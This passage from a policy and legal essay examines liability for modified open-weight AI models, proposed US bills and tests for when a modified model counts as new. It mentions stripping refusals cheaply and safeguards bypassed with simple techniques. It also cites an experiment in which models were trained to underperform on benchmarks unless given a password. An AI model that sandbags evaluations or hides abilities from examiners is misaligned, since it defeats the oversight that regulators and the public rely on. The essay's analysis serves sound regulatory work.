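American product liability is mostly state law, and courts differ on whether a manufacturer is responsible for foreseeable changes that others make to its product. New York's main rule comes from *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980). An employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker seriously injured his hand. The manufacturer knew what its customer was doing, but the state's highest court still ruled in its favour, holding that a manufacturer is not responsible when someone else disables a key safety feature, "however foreseeable that modification may have been".

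The same court limited this rule in 2014. A farmer had removed a broken plastic shield from a post hole digger and not replaced it. He lent the digger to a friend, whose 16-year-old stepdaughter lost an arm when the rotating shaft caught her jacket. A jury awarded her $8.8 million and assigned 67 per cent of the fault to companies that had made, distributed or sold the machine, and 30 per cent to the farmer.

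Writing for a 6–1 majority in *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc*, Judge Abdus-Salaam (2014) upheld the verdict. She distinguished the farmer, who had removed a shield that years of use had already destroyed, from the employer in *Robinson*, who had bypassed a working safeguard. The jury could therefore find that the shield was defective from the start. Nobody had tested how well it withstood contact with the ground, although one engineer knew this happened. The dissenting judge replied that the farmer could have fitted a new shield in half an hour for $40. He thought the jury had blamed the companies because they had more money.

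A manufacturer can also be liable in New York if it deliberately built the product to work without the safety feature, or if it failed to warn about the danger of using an altered machine. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), available from vLex, the court held that the modification defence does not always defeat a claim about missing warnings. Other courts may go further. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, recognises that manufacturers can be liable for foreseeable alterations, according to In Compliance Magazine's *When Is Misuse Reasonably Foreseeable?* An Ohio court held in 1995 that failing to design against a foreseeable misuse can be a defect.

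Someone who deliberately strips an open-weight model's refusals is like the employer who cut a hole in the gate, so the original developer would have a good defence in New York. A company that accidentally weakens the refusals while fine-tuning on harmless documents is more like the farmer in the other New York case. Fine-tuning is an ordinary use of open weights, and a safeguard that cannot survive ordinary use may have been defective from the start. A victim could also argue that safeguards like GLM-5.3's, which Anthropic's researchers bypassed with simple techniques, were defective from the start.

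Where the law holds developers liable for foreseeable modifications, a developer might be liable even when someone deliberately removes a model's safeguards, because every developer can foresee that. Liability would then depend largely on whether a safer design was available, as in the suits against Glock. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is the best candidate for a safer design so far, but Moonshot's experience with Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that it may not work well for hacking.

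### Two proposals in Congress

In the U.S. Senate, Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which would create a federal right to sue over harm from AI systems. The bill covers more kinds of harm than the EU directive, including financial loss and damage to reputation. Anyone who deploys a system and substantially modifies it would be liable as a developer. The original developer would be exempt from strict liability (liability without fault) for harm that the modification alone caused.

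But the bill defines a substantial modification as a deliberate change that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. This is almost the reverse of New York's rule, under which foreseeability does not matter when someone disables a safety feature. Any developer of an open-weight model can anticipate that people will remove its refusals, so removing them would probably not count as a substantial modification. The developer would lose the exemption, and the person who removed the refusals would not become liable as a developer on that ground. The bill would still cover a deployer who intentionally misuses a system contrary to its intended use. The sponsors could fix most of the problem by dropping the words about anticipation and keeping the authorisation test.

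The bill deals better with developers who are insolvent or beyond the reach of American courts. In those cases, the victim can recover from the company that deployed the system to the same extent as from the developer. An American business that deployed a Chinese open-weight model would therefore bear the risk that the developer could not be made to pay.

Senator Marsha Blackburn released a discussion draft with similar rules in March 2026. It would hold deployers liable as developers if they substantially modified or intentionally misused a system, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The draft would also repeal Section 230 two years after enactment, which could expose hosting sites to suits over models users upload.

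### Regulation or lawsuits

Williams and colleagues compare three approaches. Relying on tort law (the general law of civil wrongs) and voluntary guidance burdens modifiers least. Modifiers who cause no harm have no forms to file, and courts can deal with risks that legislators did not anticipate. But victims know much less than developers about how a model works, and case law develops slowly. Direct duties on modifiers would let a regulator intervene before harm occurs, but the regulator would have to supervise thousands of very different people and companies. Duties on original developers involve fewer companies, but a regulator might then have no power over a modifier who makes a model dangerous.

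Williams and colleagues would mainly require original developers to consider likely modifications when assessing risks. They would wait for evidence that modified models are causing harm before regulating modifiers. They found few verifiable examples of such harm, perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification caused it.

They also sketch how such regulation could work. It would apply only if the original model was already regulated. The modifier would have duties after knowingly and significantly weakening the safeguards, or if there was another reason to believe the change had created an unacceptable risk. Such reasons might include a warning from the developer, much better performance in a dangerous field or heavy use of compute. The modifier would have to register, then show that the change did not raise the risk to an unacceptable level or that new precautions had dealt with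 it.

This scheme would cover the $8 modification that removes a model's refusals, which the EU's compute test misses. But the modifiers who most need supervision are the least likely to register, and the scheme could miss a company that weakened a model's safeguards without realising it.

Developers of open-weight models object that they cannot control weights after release. The usual reply is that the developer alone chose to release the weights, knowing it would give up control. That justifies holding the developer responsible for what reasonable testing would have shown before release, including how the model behaves without its refusals, but not for an ability that someone else later spends millions of dollars adding. Product liability law already draws a similar line, since both the directive and New York's courts judge a product mainly by its condition when it left the manufacturer's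 control.

Hacker and Holweg propose that the original developer and the modifier share the compliance work, which they call federated compliance. The developer would test its model on standard benchmarks and publish the results. The modifier would repeat those tests on the new version, compare the results, and add tests for the intended use. Small companies could use templates and a simpler check for possible consequences, but they would remain fully liable for harm.

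They also suggest a voluntary repository of original models. A new law could presume that a developer who had not deposited a copy was responsible for harmful output, unless the developer could prove otherwise. For open-weight models, the repository would mainly provide an authenticated copy. Federated compliance suits companies that want to comply, such as the hardware chain, but does little about those who hide.

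### Contracts, and modifiers who cannot pay

Open-weight licences often disclaim liability. Under the European Union's directive, a contract cannot limit a manufacturer's liability to an injured person, and the customer with the heater never agreed to the model's licence. The AI LEAD Act would make unreasonable limits on liability unenforceable.

Companies can still divide losses among themselves, usually through an indemnity, a promise by one company to cover the other's costs. The directive also lets a company that builds a small software maker's software into its product agree not to seek repayment from that maker. A start-up that sells an adapter to a large retailer might insist on such an agreement. A licence that forbids removing the model's refusals could also help the original developer prove that it did not authorise the change.

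However, an indemnity helps only to the extent that the company giving it can pay, and a promise in a licence is worth very little if the modifier is an anonymous hobbyist. The directive offers partial remedies to victims who cannot identify a liable company in the EU. A distributor must name one, or its own supplier, within a month of a request or become liable itself. The same rule applies to some online marketplaces, but probably not to sites that only host free files. Member states can also choose to set up compensation funds.

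If the modifier cannot be found, the victim may get nothing unless a court finds the original model defective. If it does, the developer may have to pay the whole amount, because the directive does not reduce a manufacturer's liability when a third party contributed to the damage. Judges and juries will be tempted to find a defect because the developer is the only defendant with money, which is what the dissenting judge in *Hoover* suspected. If someone used a stripped model to start a pandemic, the damage would far exceed any developer's assets, so the threat of a lawsuit cannot replace testing before release.

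## Can a clear-cut test based on what a model does work?

Testing before release requires a rule about which modified models to test. Williams and colleagues suggest that the criterion should be a good guide to risk, easy to measure, hard to game and not too broad. The EU's one-third compute test is easy to measure and covers few people, but it is a poor guide to risk because it misses modifications that remove a model's refusals. A functional test should be a better guide to risk because an examiner looks at the modified model itself, but it may not be as clear as a FLOP threshold.

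Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) make a detailed proposal in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*. They wrote it as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, and it does not state the Commission's position. They ask when a modified model behaves so differently from the original that it might count as a new one. A regulator could test both models and measure the difference, or predict it from facts about the modification, such as the compute or data used.

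### Comparing ability profiles

For the first kind of direct test, an examiner gives both models tasks of known difficulty in four broad cognitive domains. The results show how hard a task each model can manage in each domain, and the four levels together form its ability profile. The distance between the profiles is the sum of the differences, ignoring whether they are gains or losses:

d = |C₁ − C₁′| + |C₂ − C₂′| + |C₃ − C₃′| + |C₄ − C₄′|

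C₁ to C₄ are the original model's levels, and C₁′ to C₄′ are the modified model's. If d is above a cut-off, the modified model counts as new. The example below uses invented domains and scores, with a cut-off of 1.5.

| | Original | Light fine-tuning on contracts | Refusals removed | Heavy training on code | Crude compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Reasoning | 3.0 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
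| Knowledge | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Planning | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Distance | – | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| New model? | – | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The heavily trained model counts as new, as most people would expect. The badly compressed model also counts as new, even though it is worse than the original at everything. A regulator concerned with danger could avoid the second result by counting only improvements.

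Pacchiardi and colleagues also considered using only the largest single difference, but they prefer the sum because it adds up over successive changes, as long as those changes affect different abilities or push the same ability in the same direction. If one company raises a model's reasoning by 0.8 and the next raises it by another 0.8, the last version is 1.6 from the first. This suggests a solution to a problem that compute tests leave open, because an examiner can compare the latest version of an open-weight model with the original file without records from the companies in between. The law would have to require this comparison. Otherwise, each company could measure its distance from the previous version and stay under the cut-off.

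The more serious difficulty is in the column for removed refusals. The modified model has almost the same abilities as the original, so the distance between them is close to zero. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model's propensities (what it tends to do) can change while its abilities stay the same, and that this affects its risk. They suggest adding a propensity profile but leave the details to future work.

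### Comparing individual answers

The second kind of direct test compares the two models' answers question by question. Pacchiardi and colleagues use a measure called Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement (CAPA), which other researchers developed for multiple-choice tests:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

To find the observed agreement on a question, the examiner multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option and adds up the products. The average over all questions goes into the formula. The expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach by chance. If p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities they give to the correct answer, and each question has k options, it is:

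expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) ÷ (k − 1)

CAPA is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected of unrelated models.

In the simplest version of CAPA, each model picks one answer per question. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly. They are both right on 70, and on 5 they give the same wrong answer, so the observed agreement is 0.75. The expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3, or about 0.65, and CAPA is about 0.28. With a cut-off of 0.5, the modified model would count as new even though it is exactly as accurate as the original and its ability profile might not have changed at all. A model can also count as unchanged when its abilities have changed, if it answers every easy question as before but does much better on the next level of difficulty.

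The full version of CAPA uses probabilities, so two identical models can score below 1. Suppose a model always gives 70 per cent to the correct answer and 10 per cent to each of the other three. Its observed agreement with an exact copy of itself is 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52. The expected agreement is also 0.52, so CAPA is 0, as if the two were unrelated. A regulator would therefore have to set the cut-off relative to the original's score against itself.

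Refusals cause another problem. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend counting only the probability a model gives to the listed options and rescaling it to add up to 100 per cent. If a model would refuse a question 99 per cent of the time, the examiner scores it on the remaining 1 per cent, and the refusal disappears from the result. That is reasonable for questions about geography, but for questions about nerve agents the examiner should count a refusal as a separate answer.

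Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer ability profiles, because general-purpose models do many things and a comparison of individual answers depends heavily on which questions the examiner chooses. But they accept that this sensitivity helps a regulator look for changes in one field. Regulators concerned with dangerous abilities usually want to do this.

### Predicting the change from its inputs

Testing every modified model would be slow, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also suggest proxies. These include the money, compute and data that went into the change, the variety of the data, and the strength of the change, such as how many parameters it affected. Each can be measured in absolute terms or relative to the original model. The one-third test is one such proxy, although the Commission did not derive its fraction from measured changes in behaviour.

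The study outlines how a regulator could test whether a proxy predicts changes in a model's abilities. The regulator would choose one common method of modification, apply it at different strengths to several models, and measure how far each model's ability profile moved. If a proxy predicted the movement well, the regulator could set a threshold for that proxy. One example is to compress GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B to 8, 6 and 4 bits per weight and compare the profiles. The study reports no results from such experiments and sets no cut-offs, which it describes as policy decisions.

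Each method would need its own threshold, because an adapter and full fine-tuning can produce similar changes with very different amounts of compute. It also matters whether the modification adds a skill or removes one, since adding one is much harder. Proxies could still reduce the amount of testing. If experiments showed that ordinary adapters trained on small sets of business documents rarely change a model's profile, a regulator could exempt them, though not adapters trained to remove refusals, even small ones.

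The study's list of changes to a model does not include scaffolding, better prompts or different ways of choosing among the model's answers. A functional test of the weights alone would therefore not count a new scaffold as a change, and neither would a compute test.

### Adding a check for risk

Hacker and Holweg start from risk instead of similarity. They first consider two simpler rules. A regulator could treat every fine-tuned model as substantially modified until tests prove otherwise, but many small companies lack the skill to run those tests. It could instead treat small changes as harmless, but even a little fine-tuning can make a model behave badly in ways its modifier did not expect.

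Their own test combines compute with consequence scanning, and either part can make the modifier a provider. The scan comes from failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that ranks possible failures by severity, frequency and ease of detection. A model that searches an ordinary company archive would usually pass, but the same model connected to a nuclear regulator's files might not, so the scan can cover some scaffolding. The scan is also why they typically treat removing refusals from a model's weights as a substantial modification.

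This test gives better answers than the compute test or the ability profile, but it is not clear-cut. Hacker and Holweg look for "major risks" without defining how large a risk must be to count as major. They would also treat some changes as insubstantial if the model improved on the risks most relevant to its purpose and became worse on only one other risk. Judge O'Connor objected that the eight factors for gun kits have no weights or threshold, and the same objection would apply here.

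Tests for a few named abilities, each with a pass mark, would be more predictable, provided that examiners can measure those abilities reliably.

### How sharp the line can be

The choice of benchmark can decide the result. Cursor's Composer 2 improved on its base model by 25 points on one coding test and by 0.7 points on another. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) points out that if a high score brings duties, companies also have a reason to choose tests that make a model look weak. A company could also train the model to do badly on purpose. The paper cites an experiment in which researchers trained versions of GPT-4 and Claude whose benchmark scores depended on whether the prompt contained a password. It compares this to Volkswagen's "defeat devices", which reduced a car's emissions during official tests. A regulator can make both tactics harder by choosing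 the tests itself and keeping some questions secret.

Chance also affects scores. Suppose a law covered any model that builds a complete browser attack in at least 10 per cent of attempts. GLM-5.3 did so in 50 of 410 attempts, or 12.2 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 9 to 15 per cent, so the model's true rate could be below the threshold. At the same success rate, an examiner would need about 850 attempts to place the whole interval above 10 per cent. More attempts narrow the interval but never eliminate the uncertainty, so the law would have to specify whether it covers a model whose interval includes the threshold.

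A larger problem is that a model's score depends on how hard the examiner tries. If a model succeeds in 2 per cent of attempts and the attempts are independent, it has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 50. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount of compute for each request can improve a model as much as using about 100 times more training compute. This improvement requires no change to the weights. The rifle's firing rate in *Cargill* similarly depended on the shooter as well as the gun.

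The law therefore has to fix the number of attempts, the tools and the budget. A model that succeeds under those conditions clearly has the ability, but if it fails, someone with a better method might still get it to succeed. Examiners can allow for this by setting the threshold below the level that worries them, though the law will then cover some harmless models.

### Retrained copies

Some companies train a new copy of their modified model for each customer, or whenever they have new data, rather than releasing a single version. Choi and colleagues studied how much such copies vary. They combined nine models with four sizes of training set and ran each of the 36 combinations 59 times, for 2,124 runs. The average score reached the required accuracy for 27 combinations, but in 15 of those, more than one in ten copies missed it.

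The same variation could put one customer's copy above a legal cut-off and the next customer's below it. To show that copies rarely cross the line, a company would have to train and test many of them. If none crosses, the number of runs it needs is:

N ≥ log δ ÷ log(1 − ε)

Here ε is the largest acceptable share of copies above the cut-off, and δ is the acceptable chance of wrongly approving a method that exceeds that share. N is 22 if both are 10 per cent and 459 if both are 1 per cent. The contract-law fine-tuning in the earlier EU example cost about $8,000, so 22 runs would cost about $176,000 and 459 runs about $3.7 million, not including testing.

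A modifier who posts a single file can avoid this expense because an examiner can test that file directly. The problem mainly affects services that retrain automatically and do not check every copy.

### The cost for small modifiers

Even one round of testing may cost far more than the modification. Kimi K3 used about 2.6 million tokens per solved programming task in one scaffold, so 642 such tasks would take roughly 1.7 billion tokens. At $1 per million tokens, the test would cost about $1,700, roughly 200 times the cost of removing a model's refusals. A small company also needs someone who can run the test properly and interpret the result.

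Hacker and Holweg's proposal for federated compliance would reduce this burden by letting modifiers reuse the original developer's tests. A regulator could also limit testing to people who publish or sell modified models and to the few abilities it considers dangerous. If an anonymous hobbyist posts a stripped model, the regulator could do the testing.

### How developers can avoid input tests

Functional tests are costly and uncertain, which makes input tests, such as those based on compute, more attractive. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that developers can usually measure a model's abilities only after training. That is too late for a company deciding whether to spend $28 million on a modification. But compute is a proxy for ability, which is a proxy for risk, and developers can reduce compute without reducing risk.

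Yew and colleagues call such conduct "avoision", because it lies between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. The AI Act was new when they wrote, so most of their examples are predictions based on other industries. The simplest method is to stop training just below a threshold. Developers can also spread training over many computers in different places, which makes the total computation hard to measure and gives them an excuse for not knowing it.

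A company can also split training into stages. It trains a model with less compute than the threshold, then adds more training and calls it fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos noticed that Executive Order 14110 did not specify whether to add the two amounts. They recommended counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original compute, whether in one round or several. They derived this figure from published data on how a model's prediction error falls as training compute rises. The error varies by about 1 per cent, so they took a 2 per cent fall as the smallest reliable improvement. If r is the ratio of new to old compute, then:

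r^(−0.15) = 0.98, so r ≈ 1.144

A developer therefore needs 14.4 per cent more compute, which Pistillo and Villalobos rounded up. Their derivation is better than the one the Commission offers for its one-third figure, but it shows when someone could detect a general improvement, not when the improvement is dangerous. They themselves cite a technique that greatly improved some abilities with 0.1 to 1 per cent of the original compute.

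When several companies share the work, one remedy is to add up their compute. Hacker and Holweg report that the EU's AI Office proposed this in a consultation document for cases where the combined total first crosses 10²⁵ FLOP. That rule would have covered a model that starts just below the limit and passes it after a 22 per cent addition.

Distillation is harder to deal with. A company could train a large "teacher" model, keep it private and sell only a smaller "student" trained on its answers. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and similar techniques can reduce the necessary compute by a factor of up to ten. They suggest regulating any model whose teacher was above the threshold, or lowering the threshold tenfold for distilled models. The tenfold figure is uncertain because, for distillation, it depends largely on how much smaller the students are, and a smaller model may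 also be less able. In the comparison they plot at equal performance, distillation reduced compute by 60 per cent, or a factor of two and a half. The rule about teachers is more convincing, at least when the same company owns both models.

Developers can write better instructions for a model instead of training it. Yew and colleagues expect some companies to do this so that they can deny having substantially modified a high-risk system, even if fine-tuning would have had the same effect. They call the technique "prompt-tuning", but engineers often use that term for training a small set of extra numbers that the software places before the user's text. Pacchiardi and colleagues count that training as fine-tuning, so a company that relies on the distinction between writing instructions and fine-tuning needs to know which kind of "prompt-tuning" its engineers used.

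Input thresholds also become outdated even when no one tries to avoid them. In the 1990s, American export controls defined supercomputers by the number of theoretical operations they could perform each second. Ordinary computers soon exceeded the limit, and the government had to keep raising it until the measure itself became useless. California's legislators tried to prevent this in a May 2024 draft of SB 1047 by also covering models likely to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024, but the final bill dropped that clause.

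A functional test closes most of these loopholes because the examiner does not need to know how a model gained its ability. The test's main weakness is that a developer can hide the ability from the examiner.

### A purpose test for one kind of model

In February 2025 the British government proposed, in its Crime and Policing Bill, to ban AI models optimised for creating child sexual abuse material. The word "optimised" focuses on what someone made the model to do, and evidence of that could include its training images, its name and how its maker advertised it. A general image generator would not meet that description merely because someone could misuse it.

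A purpose test is unusually well suited to models built to produce illegal images. It needs no compute threshold, so it can apply to a small adapter that costs a few dollars to train. Prosecutors may be able to prove the purpose from the training data without producing illegal images themselves. Hardly anyone has a lawful reason to build such a model, so the test is unlikely to cover honest modifiers. The clause on pistol switches works for similar reasons.

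A clear-cut test would be much less useful for refusals in general, because removing them helps both lawful users and criminals. Sellers can also describe a specialised product in general terms. Yew and colleagues expect some companies to present educational systems as general-purpose models, because the AI Act's rules for high-risk educational systems are stricter.

### Approving changes in advance

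Another alternative is for regulators to approve planned changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration does this for some medical devices that contain AI. The maker describes the changes it plans, how it will test them and how they could affect safety. If the agency approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. The AI Act's exclusion for planned changes to high-risk systems works similarly.

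The difficulty is predicting what a planned change will do. A developer could in principle calculate how far a given amount of fine-tuning can alter a model's behaviour and include that limit in the plan. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique for doing this and doubt one will appear soon.

A regulator could instead approve a training method after testing many copies, but only for the data the developer used. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, one method trained a small model to detect false answers to questions and produced no failures in 59 runs. When they applied the same settings to dialogue, 20 of 29 runs failed. A hospital's plan to retrain a model every month on the same kind of records might be acceptable, but a plan to retrain it on whatever records the hospital collects would be too vague.

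The person modifying an open-weight model is usually someone the original developer doesn't know and who never submitted a plan. Williams and colleagues suggest that original developers leave a "buffer" in their safety assessments for likely modifications. A developer could test its model after common kinds of fine-tuning and publish the limits within which its assessment still holds. Modifiers who stayed within those limits would not need a full assessment of their own. This would help a law firm that trains an adapter on its contracts, but the developer could hardly extend the buffer to removing the model's refusals unless the model was safe without them.

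### Four tests applied to four changes

Suppose a law addresses attacks on computer networks. A modified system meets the input test if the change used more than a third of the original training compute. It meets the functional test if it completes an attack without human help when an examiner runs it with fixed tools and a fixed number of attempts. It meets the convertibility test if someone could make it do so for less than $10,000, and the purpose test if someone designed or advertised it for attacks.

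A functional test of this kind can be clear enough for a statute because it concerns one named ability under stated conditions. Clearly defining when a model is "new" in general is much harder. Even for the narrower test, legislators still have to decide whether examiners test the weights alone or the running system, and whether the model's refusals stay in place. If examiners remove the refusals first, the functional test treats safeguard removal the same way a convertibility test does. The table assumes that the refusals stay in place and shows whether each change creates a newly regulated system.

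| Change | Input test | Functional test | Convertibility test | Purpose test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy retraining | Yes, if it uses more than a third of the original compute | Yes, if the new version can complete an attack and the original could not | Yes, if the new version meets the test and the original did not | Only if the modifier trained or advertised it for attacks |
| Safeguard removal | No, because it uses almost no compute | Yes, if refusals were all that stopped the original | No, because the original already met the test | Unclear for a general version; yes for one advertised for attacks |
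| Scaffolding | No, because it adds no training compute | Yes, if examiners test the running system and the scaffold supplies what was missing; no, if they test only the weights | No, if the scaffold costs less than $10,000, because the original already met the test | No for a general tool; yes for one designed for attacks |
| Light fine-tuning | No | Usually no; yes, if it adds the missing skill or weakens the refusals enough | Usually no, because if a cheap change is enough, the original already met the test | Depends on the training data and advertising |
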